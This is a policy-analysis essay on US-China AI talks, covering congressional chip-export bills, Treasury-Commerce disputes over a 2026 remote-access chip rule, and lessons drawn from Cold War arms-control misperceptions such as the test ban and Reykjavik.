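An American president can loosen chip controls without a vote in Congress, as Trump did in December 2025 when he opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200. So for most of 2026, Congress's dislike of chip sales limited Trump only as much as he let it. Three bills would restrict the sales by law.

| Bill | Main provision | Likely effect on what Washington could offer |
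|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell family | The H200 would remain the best chip on offer |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Beijing might find the chips less acceptable |
| Match Act | Has Washington negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then extend its controls to their companies | Washington could offer much less equipment |

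Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public on 4 December. Lau and colleagues describe the chip ban as permanent, but Eastland, writing later, says it would last at least 18 months. The difference matters for the talks because Trump could at least promise to reconsider sales when a temporary ban ended.

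These bills would reduce the chip access Washington can offer and might also increase how much Beijing needs. Chinese researchers have already objected that American testing of the H200 creates a risk of hidden access, and a tracking requirement would add to that worry if it covered chips sold to China. The bills would still let Trump offer the H200, which Beijing has mostly refused. They would restrict chipmaking equipment, which would probably be worth more to Beijing.

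The ban in the AI Overwatch Act needs no further vote, but another part of the Act may constrain the president less than it seems to. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the original House bill would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences and let it block one by enacting a joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

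The bills have support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, long before the scandal that gave the bills their momentum. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American intelligence officials suspected her of being a Chinese agent. Huang says he never believed this, and China's foreign ministry has called the allegation unfounded. The Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, with majorities of at least 259–173 and 56–44 from the following January. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (The Business Times) suggests that the election result gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms while they still could.

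Trump might have little choice about signing the bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says the president wants its military spending and money for the war with Iran. That is a strong reason to sign, but West goes too far when he says Trump will "have to sign", since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him. Congress would probably override a veto in 2026 too, if the votes in January are any guide.

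The White House has also helped write the restrictions it is supposed to be resisting. It added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act and gave technical advice on the Match Act, without endorsing either, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If American negotiators tell Beijing that Congress limits what they can offer, Chinese officials can fairly answer that the administration helped shape some of those limits.

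### What the companies wanted

A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill. The act would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Jim Banks, the senator behind it, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Weeks later, Trump agreed to the H200 sales. A Chinese analyst would reasonably have concluded that Nvidia had more influence than Congress.

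That conclusion proved wrong within a year. Huang resigned on 12 November. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back 11 days later, but his return only made lawmakers keener on the bills. Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use its location-tracking software, after an industry group it belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The makers of chipmaking equipment did a little better. The Match Act would originally have stopped companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but it would now only require them to get American permission.

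The case against the bills doesn't depend on Huang's reputation. He argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market to grow in. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the columnist Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to leave the restrictions out of the defence bill for the sake of the American chip industry. But American companies disagree about the chip controls. Anthropic's chief executive wants to keep them, so a Chinese official who treats American companies as one lobby will misjudge what they want from the talks.

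### Treasury against Commerce

In November 2026 the Treasury was pushing to restrict chips, and the Commerce Department was holding back, partly for diplomatic reasons. An outsider would usually expect a treasury to worry about money and a commerce department to want exports.

The dispute was about Megaspeed. Anonymous sources told Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that in a White House meeting on 5 November, Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the company wasn't on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The Commerce Department denies this, but Bessent made the same complaint publicly eight days later. He told CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting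 Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

On 16 November Trump confirmed the split, telling reporters that one of the two wanted good relations with China, the other wanted a confrontation, and he understood both. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*, he said that Lutnick "might have delayed" action on Megaspeed to avoid a blow-up, and that he would not dismiss Lutnick. The department listed Megaspeed a week later. By then Bessent was back from Shenzhen and playing down the dispute, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

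Bessent wanted tighter chip limits, while Lutnick was more worried about provoking China. Beijing could easily assume the reverse, because Bessent leads the AI talks and speaks warmly about cooperation. A Chinese official who asked him for chips in return for safety commitments would be asking a leading supporter of the restrictions. Lutnick had no leading role in the AI dialogue.

The dispute should also make Beijing cautious about Trump's promises. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* cites a Washington Post report that Trump told Lutnick three times to pursue more chip restrictions, and that Lutnick pushed back each time. If this is right, a cabinet member could delay the president's instructions for months, and might do the same to a concession Trump promised Xi.

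### The chip rule of 16 November

The November rule closes a gap in the older controls, which covered shipments of chips but let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

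The rule could hurt Chinese developers considerably. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh reports these figures in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia.

The Commerce Department issued the rule but, unusually, says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, repeats the phrase. Beijing therefore couldn't dismiss the rule as the work of officials who had nothing to do with the AI dialogue. On 10 November Bessent had given a speech in New York about building a "constructive relationship" with China. Six days later his department, the Treasury,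 had written new limits on Chinese companies, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

The scandal in Washington is a simpler explanation for that timing than a message to Xi. Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November, and on the same day three House committee chairmen called for four chip bills, including one on remote access, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. Bessent criticised Lutnick on Friday, and the rule came out on Monday. The scandal can't explain the whole rule, because nobody could have drafted it over a weekend, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it "long-awaited". But it probably explains why the administration wanted to publish the rule then.

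The rule is therefore weaker evidence of American resolve than it first seems. A government that cared little about chips would normally avoid publishing a rule that risked trouble in Shenzhen, but that week it might have published it anyway to quieten Congress.

The rule also gives Trump some flexibility. It requires licences, which officials can grant, and it exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to apply, and the department is taking comments until 19 January. The administration could soften the terms during that time without repealing the rule. It would lose much of this flexibility if Congress passed the remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act.

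China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it departed from what the two countries had agreed. Xi still met Trump, perhaps because he thought the rule was aimed mainly at an American audience, or because he valued the meeting more than a protest.

### Whether China negotiates as one actor

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that Washington will enter any AI negotiation under pressure from an open domestic debate, while Beijing will bring "a more unified state position". American courts, companies, journalists and campaigners all influence AI policy. In China the state has dismantled most of the independent organisations that might do so, and company founders have learned to stay out of politics. In one survey, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang warns against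 taking the Chinese figure at face value because the country censors criticism.

Wang gives good evidence that outsiders can't force Beijing to act, but this doesn't show that everyone inside the system agrees. Some of Wang's own examples suggest that they don't. Censors removed articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island".

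In China, the clearest disagreement is between the state and its companies. Beijing blocked most imports of the H200 while Chinese firms paid inflated prices for servers that contained it. Companies also rented computing power abroad, and a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers worried about an American ban on Chinese open models. These companies would probably accept American terms that their government rejects. So if a Chinese official tells Bessent that "Chinese industry" cannot accept a condition, the official may not have consulted the companies.

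Ministries also differ, at least in emphasis. Global Times reported that in September the commerce ministry listed the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi talked about "globally-applicable rules and standards" and keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The minister of state security has warned about AI in the hands of hostile forces. A trade bargain, a set of global rules and a defence against foreign models would be quite different agreements. But each ministry may only be talking about its own job, and their statements don't contradict each other.

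Experts have more freedom to disagree. Cai Cuihong wants exchanges on testing but opposes rules written by Washington alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would rather start with AI and nuclear weapons, and involve other nuclear states. Their views are useful guides to what Beijing might consider, but neither expert can stop it from signing an agreement.

On this evidence, Wang is mostly right about who can block a deal. In Washington, Congress can write limits that the president has to obey, and a single cabinet member may be able to delay his orders. No comparable check is visible in Beijing once Xi has decided. Disagreements within China probably matter more before he decides, when ministries are advising him, and afterwards, when companies have to comply. American negotiators should worry less about ratification in China than about whether a Chinese developer that wants to release a model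 would wait for the tests its government had promised.

Unity also has a drawback for Beijing. Putnam observed that a dictatorship's diplomats can less credibly claim that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. Bessent can point to 42 votes against 2. A Chinese negotiator who claims to be constrained at home can only mean that Xi has imposed the constraint, which Xi could also lift.

But a divided government is also a less reliable partner. Before the May summit, Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that she expected Beijing to offer little in return for American concessions on technology, because it thought Washington would eventually reverse them. She also expected resistance from Congress and the bureaucracy to deter Trump from a bigger deal. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai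 Institutes for International Studies similarly argued that Trump might welcome Chinese investment but could find it hard to allow. So when Beijing demands that Washington act first, it may be worried about American politics rather than testing American resolve.

### What the choice of delegates reveals

Both governments moved the AI talks from the foreign-policy officials who handled them in 2024 to He Lifeng and Bessent, who are also responsible for tariffs and trade. That put the talks in the channel the two governments use to make deals.

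For Beijing, He's rank is an advantage. As a vice premier, he stands above the individual ministries, so he can trade something one controls for something another wants. A foreign ministry official could discuss principles but could hardly offer rare earths. The change also means that an unrelated quarrel over tariffs could hold up a discussion of dangerous AI agents.

At the New York session in September, Bessent could not have promised to change the chip rules, because Commerce still controlled them. By November his own department was writing them. If he told He in December that some limit could change, the statement would deserve more weight than it would have in September, at least until the defence bill passed. But the government's model testers work at a centre that the Commerce Department set up, so an exchange of testing methods would probably still need the cooperation of Lutnick,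 whom Bessent criticised on television.

Knowing who leads each delegation reveals little about whether either side is ready for technical work, as the mismatched delegations at Geneva had already shown. An analyst should look at the rest of the delegations under He and Bessent. Engineers who test models would suggest that a government expects to discuss testing, while trade lawyers would suggest that it expects to discuss chips. If China's foreign ministry took the lead again, Washington could expect to hear more about global rules and probably get fewer of the concessions that He could have offered.

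## Checking the reading against known errors

Misreadings can also come from habit, even when an analyst knows a demand's exact wording and who insisted on it. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) defines misperception to include wrong inferences about another state, wrong estimates of what an action will lead to, and wrong predictions of how others will react. He thinks nobody can draw definitive conclusions about how misperception affects war, because there are so many kinds of each. Similarly, historians of arms control can often show that a government misread a condition, but find it much harder to show that the mistake changed the outcome.

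### Seeing a plan behind accident or fear

In an earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argues that governments tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials regard suspicion as their duty, and people who know they mean no harm find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. Governments also tend to overestimate how centralised and coordinated a rival is. They see its final decision but not the arguments and muddle behind it, so they settle on a tidy explanation they would not accept for a decision of their own.

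One of his examples is a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s. The American and German governments were trying to settle it while their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy, so each grew more suspicious.

A Chinese official could have made a similar mistake about the American chip rule of November 2026 by assuming it was timed to put pressure on Xi rather than issued in reaction to the Nvidia scandal.

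Jervis adds that governments take too much credit when a rival does what they want. When the rival does something unwelcome, they blame its character and overlook their own part in provoking it. If China keeps its most capable models closed, as MacCarthy says it has begun to do, American officials may believe their warnings worked. Chinese regulators had their own reasons, and officials who overlooked those reasons would expect too much from the next warning.

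Jervis supports these claims with historical episodes and experiments on perception. He did not count cases, and says only that there "seem to be" more false alarms than missed threats. He also thinks that some hostility is real. In *Psychology and Security*, he writes that Soviet leaders would have tried to expand their influence as long as the United States stayed capitalist and they saw opportunities.

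He also warns that a government that corrects for excessive suspicion may end up worse off. If trusting a hostile state does four times as much damage as suspecting a frightened one, suspicion is the better policy whenever the chance of hostility is above 20%. That is a reason for a leader to act cautiously, but not for an analyst to report a 20% chance as 60%. If the analyst has already built caution into the estimate, the leader will add it a second time.

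### Leaders and intelligence services notice different things

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) found that leaders often relied on their own theories and on impressions from meetings to judge another state's intentions, while intelligence services mostly inferred intentions from weapons. The book tested the idea that the most convincing evidence of a state's intentions is action that requires a sacrifice from that state. Impressions from meetings are vivid but require no such sacrifice. The book examined American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

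Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, at four summits between 1985 and 1988 and came to think of him as a friend. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them began to receive exit permits. In September 1987, the Soviet foreign minister privately assured Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year, and Shultz believed him. Both men also took account of actions that required the Soviet Union to give something up, including the withdrawal when it began.

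Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary for most of those years, acknowledged in 1990 that Gorbachev had dropped every "non-negotiable" Soviet demand on intermediate-range missiles and had agreed to the treaty Reagan wanted. He still didn't think this meant Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. Yarhi-Milo mentions several possible reasons, including that Weinberger had spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan or Shultz had.

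American intelligence agencies were slower than Reagan to change their minds. Throughout 1987 and 1988, they treated Gorbachev's initiatives in their joint estimates as tactics to gain time while the Soviet economy recovered. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Even five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

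Leaders' instincts can mislead them. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted his when he met Hitler in September 1938 and took him for "a man who could be relied upon". Germany occupied Prague six months later. Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not assess whether her subjects judged correctly, so her study can't show which kind of evidence is better.

An analyst can still use it to see what a source is likely to miss. Trump's remark that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence" was only an impression from a meeting. McGuire's estimates of China's computing power can't show whether Beijing would keep a promise to test its models.

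### Marking down a rival's offer

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, psychologists at Stanford University, studied it with colleagues in 1986. They stopped pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area and described a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once and eliminate the rest over the following years. When they attributed the plan to Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

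Gorbachev really had proposed something similar that January. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, his proposal surprised the Reagan administration and set off more than a month of internal debate. Reagan's reply addressed only the first part of the proposal. That reaction may have had little to do with reactive devaluation, because officials knew the details of the proposal and had reason to object to some of them.

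*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) also describes an experiment with Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments in companies operating in South Africa. The students compared two possible concessions. Stanford could immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military, or it could set a deadline for selling all its South African holdings if apartheid continued.

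| What the students heard | Share who thought the immediate partial sale was the bigger concession |
|---|---|
| Stanford was about to set the deadline | 85% |
| Neither plan was imminent | 69% |
| Stanford was about to make the partial sale | 40% |

So each plan looked better when the university was about to adopt the other one. When a negotiator grants part of a demand, the other side may then care more about the part it didn't get.

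Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the effect in a violent conflict. Israeli Jews thought less of an actual Israeli peace plan when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians rather than to Israel's own government. In a further study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. Sharing a nationality with the author evidently did not always prevent the effect, since Jewish "hawks", unlike "doves", thought that a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries.

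Some of this discounting is reasonable, because who wrote a plan is evidence about what it contains. Suppose a plan is equally likely to benefit Washington alone, Beijing alone, or both. An American who doesn't know who wrote it should put the chance that it benefits Washington at two in three. If Beijing wrote it, it is unlikely to benefit Washington alone, so the chance falls to about one in two. An American who puts it at one in five has discounted the plan too much. The Bay Area survey can't show how much of the fall from 80% to 44% was reasonable caution, because pedestrians couldn't easily check whether a simple plan had a hidden catch.

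These studies tested students and members of the public. Officials know more about the subject, which might protect them, but they also have careers and reputations invested in distrusting the other side. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Joshua Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and found that scholars had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. The comparison covered many kinds of decision, so it is indirect evidence about reactive devaluation, but it gives us less reason to assume that diplomats are immune.

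Maoz and colleagues also examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who made it. Proposals on AI can easily be interpreted in different ways. Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion of joint testing could be read as a useful exchange between engineers or as a way to obtain American secrets, and an American reader will probably decide which it is before asking for details.

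### Three inspections or eight: the test ban, 1962–63

By the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests for several years. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from abroad, but they could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

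| Date | Yearly inspections Washington wanted | Yearly inspections Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

On 30 October 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis, the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in New York. Afterwards, the Soviet government believed that two to four inspections a year would satisfy the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three in a letter to President John F. Kennedy on 19 December. Kennedy replied on 28 December that there had been a misunderstanding, since Dean remembered giving only a figure between eight and ten.

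Nobody has established what Dean said. He denied mentioning the lower figure, but he had a reputation for going beyond his instructions. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, also seems to have encouraged a Soviet scientist that autumn to think that a renewed offer of about three could lead to a compromise. Khrushchev may therefore have had two American sources for his belief, neither of whom could commit the president.

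The two leaders also disagreed about what the inspections were for, and this probably did more harm than the disputed conversation. Khrushchev wrote that he understood Kennedy needed some inspections to get a treaty through the Senate. On that view, three would do as well as eight. American officials wanted inspections to deter cheating, and had based their figures partly on the number of tremors that instruments couldn't identify. They had lowered their demand from at least 12 and expected Moscow to raise its offer. Moscow instead repeated its offer of 1960, which Khrushchev considered a painful concession and the Americans considered no movement at all.

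In April 1963 Khrushchev gave his version to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who was carrying messages between the two leaders. He said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections by assuring them that this would produce a treaty, and that the Americans had then asked for eight, which made him look foolish. Khrushchev had an obvious reason to tell an American this, but the complaint is plausible. He had used up political credit at home on a figure that nobody in Washington had confirmed.

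Washington reduced its demand to seven inspections in February, and Moscow would not go above three. Soviet negotiators also refused to discuss how inspections would work, such as how large an area the inspectors could search, until the two sides had settled the number. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. Moscow had rejected the same offer from the United States and Britain in August 1962. This time negotiators finished the text within ten days of meeting in Moscow, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

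Historians disagree about how much the misunderstanding mattered. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, later regretted that the governments had given up on a complete ban when the gap over inspections was so small. Others doubt that any number would have worked. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members distrusted even seven inspections, and the American military chiefs opposed a complete ban. The sceptics probably have the better case, because even if the governments had agreed on five inspections, they would still have had to negotiate the details of each inspection, and Kennedy would still have had to persuade the Senate. But the misunderstanding did make Khrushchev less willing to bargain over the number when the gap was smaller than it had ever been.

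The partial treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did not stop the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union both continued testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

### The offer that Moscow was expected to refuse

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new American missiles in response. On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if Moscow scrapped the SS-20 and its older intermediate-range missiles.

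Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, thought it absurd to expect Moscow to give up missiles it had already built in exchange for American ones that weren't there yet. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, was the proposal's main champion, and critics have long suspected that he liked it because Moscow would refuse. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* treats the proposal as part of the administration's adjustment to the antinuclear mood of the time. Reagan, who disliked nuclear weapons altogether, seems to have meant it. So there was no single answer for a Soviet analyst trying to judge whether Washington was sincere.

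Moscow did refuse, and for several years Haig's judgement looked right. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would have left each side 75 missile launchers in Europe, but neither government accepted it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived.

Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and made concessions one at a time. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he stopped insisting that British and French missiles count towards the total, and agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe if each side could keep 100 warheads elsewhere. In July 1987 he gave up those 100 as well, along with a class of shorter-range missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, and under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed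 846.

American officials had decades of evidence that Moscow opposed foreign inspections, and in early 1987 they demanded the right to look for hidden missiles almost anywhere at short notice. But Moscow had already accepted inspections of military exercises in the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, and in 1987 it accepted them for missiles too. American intelligence agencies and defence companies then had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors at their own sites, and in August 1987 Washington scaled back its demand. The final treaty allowed inspections of listed sites and permanent monitors at one missile plant in each country, which was still far more than Moscow had allowed before.

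The officials who expected a refusal had judged the Soviet leaders of 1981 correctly but then failed to notice how much had changed. Their mistake didn't prevent the treaty and may even have helped, because a government that expected its offer to be accepted might have proposed something less drastic. It did cause some embarrassment in 1987, when Washington had to withdraw an inspection demand that the Soviets had accepted.

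The larger dispute is over why Gorbachev agreed. Admirers of Reagan's early policy credit the military build-up and the missiles deployed in 1983. *Elusive Equality*, a dissertation on the treaty's history, emphasises the role of new ideas and personal relationships in Gorbachev's decision to stop pursuing nuclear equality. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues that Reagan's sincerity and goodwill reassured Gorbachev, while many of Reagan's advisers distrusted the Soviet leader. Pressure alone doesn't explain the timing well, because the Soviets walked out of talks when the missiles were deployed in 1983, and the concessions came years later from a different leader. But without the American missiles in Europe, Gorbachev would have had nothing to gain from the zero option.

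### The laboratory condition at Reykjavik

In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, some of them based in space. Soviet leaders objected that a country with a working shield could strike first and survive the reply. The speech puzzled Soviet scientists for another reason. Von Hippel (2013) recounts in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that they asked American colleagues who had opposed missile defence whether they had changed their minds.

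At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to make deep cuts in long-range missiles and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the second day, he and Reagan were discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev made all of this conditional on a US promise to test space-based defences only in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

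Reagan thought that confining SDI to the laboratory would kill it. The condition would certainly have made the programme harder to defend in Congress, but much of the work was at an early stage, and the leaders never settled how much testing a "laboratory" would allow. Reagan also believed that promising to share the technology would calm Soviet fears. Gorbachev answered that the United States wouldn't even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. China could give much the same answer now if the United States offered to share AI safety technology while withholding chips.

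It is less clear what Gorbachev feared. According to The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War*, Soviet leaders rightly thought that the United States was unlikely to deploy such a system, and planned to answer it with more missiles or cheap countermeasures. If so, the condition was out of proportion to the danger. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, written by someone who had worked on SDI, describes the same puzzle and looks for part of the explanation in Oleg Baklanov, who led the Soviet military industry, and in Polyus, a Soviet experiment with a laser in space. A state may demand limits on a rival's programme partly because of a programme of its own.

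In February 1986 Gorbachev told the American senator Edward Kennedy that a deal on intermediate-range missiles did not have to wait for one on SDI. At Reykjavik he tied the two together and gave up an extraordinary agreement rather than drop the condition, so an observer there would have called it firm. On 28 February 1987 he separated them again. The INF Treaty followed within ten months, with no limit on SDI.

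Several things had changed by then. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued publicly in Moscow that SDI would never work against a capable opponent and that the Soviet Union should stop holding up other agreements over it. Congress was cutting the programme's budget. Gorbachev also needed a foreign success while he tried to reform the economy. Historians weigh these factors differently, but the Polyus launch can't have persuaded him, because it took place in May 1987, after the decision, and failed.

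Moscow had not abandoned the condition altogether and continued to link long-range missiles to limits on missile defence until September 1989. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that Washington's idea of strategic stability had prevailed over Moscow's, rather than the two sides reaching a shared view.

The quarrel over the laboratory clearly prevented an agreement at Reykjavik. It is less clear that it prevented disarmament, because many American military leaders and allies were horrified by what Reagan had nearly agreed to and might have stopped him from carrying it out. Von Hippel has imagined a history in which the superpowers reached arms agreements earlier, but Levine (2015) questions how much confidence such reconstructions deserve in *Arms reduction and alternate Cold War histories*. The Arms Control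 Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* makes the more modest claim that the summit produced nothing concrete but gave new energy to the negotiations.

### Checks before answering a condition

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy seven weeks after Dean's conversation with Kuznetsov, and in that time nobody sent the figure back to Washington to confirm it. A one-page note would have exposed the problem before Khrushchev went to his ministers. American and Chinese officials will face the same risk when they discuss how quickly to report an AI incident. Their note should include what the number is for and when the clock starts, because two delegations could agree on 48 hours while one counts from the intrusion and the other from its discovery.

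Before a government makes a demand it expects the other side to refuse, it should ask its own agencies and companies what would happen if the other side accepted. For example, before demanding access to Chinese data centres, Washington would need to know whether American developers could tolerate Chinese inspectors in theirs.

Gorbachev's condition on SDI blocked different agreements at different times, so an analyst should keep a separate, dated entry for each agreement a condition might block. A Chinese demand for chips might block a treaty on testing without blocking an incident channel. Jervis points out that people easily explain away contrary evidence when it arrives a little at a time, as Moscow's concessions on inspection and on British and French missiles did. So every few months, someone should put all the evidence against the current reading on one page.

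Jervis also recommends deciding in advance what would count against a belief. For example, an American analyst could write down now whether Beijing's agreement to joint testing, with American chip limits still in place, would be evidence of real concern about safety or of an attempt to steal secrets. If the analyst would see acceptance as attempted theft and refusal as bad faith, no Chinese answer could change the analyst's belief. Weinberger seems to have held this kind of belief about Moscow.

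Convenient combinations of beliefs also deserve suspicion. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought giving in would be disastrous also tended to think Moscow would back down, while those who thought the concession bearable expected Moscow to fight. But the harm a base would do to Finland did not determine whether Moscow was bluffing. In the same way, an American who considers chip sales dangerous may find it easy to believe that Beijing will talk without them.

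To guard against reactive devaluation, an agency can remove the names from a proposal and ask some of its analysts to assess the terms before they learn who wrote it. Once they know, they can lower their assessment to allow for anything the author might know that they don't. The agency can also assign someone to argue the unpopular side. Jervis gives the example of the Soviet ships that sailed to Cuba in 1962 with unusually large hatches, riding high in the water because their cargo was bulky but light. He thinks only a person trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this and realise that the cargo was probably missiles.

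Outsiders can help if the analyst takes into account who they are. The Soviet scientists who wrote to American colleagues after Reagan's speech were right to ask, but they asked opponents of missile defence, who could explain why a shield wouldn't work and were poorly placed to explain why the president wanted one. A Chinese official who consults only American safety researchers, or an American who consults only the Chinese scholars who attend Track Two meetings, will have the same problem.

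## Choosing a response

After estimating how likely its rival is to stay away from the talks, a government still has to respond to the rival's precondition. It can concede, refuse, offer a trade, stall, change the forum or leave the wording vague. Some of these responses are safe even if the estimate is wrong.

### When conceding beats refusing

Suppose talks are worth 100 points to a state, and its rival says it won't attend without a concession that would lose the state 60. If the state concedes, it gains 40 whether the rival was firm or flexible. If it refuses, a flexible rival comes anyway and the state gains 100, while a firm rival stays away and the state gains nothing. When the chance of a firm rival is 60%, refusing is worth 40 on average, the same as conceding. Above 60%, conceding is better.

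The earlier example of 100 states produced readings of 39% after a cheap announcement and 79% after a costly one.

| Chance that the rival is firm | Refuse | Concede | Concede, if this invites later demands costing 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 61 | 40 | 15 |
| 79% | 21 | 40 | 15 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 | 15 |

A reading of 39% therefore favours refusing, and one of 79% favours conceding. The last column accounts for the risk, in Hwang's model, that a state that concedes once will face worse offers. If the loss from later demands is 25, the threshold rises to 85%, and the state should refuse even at 79%.

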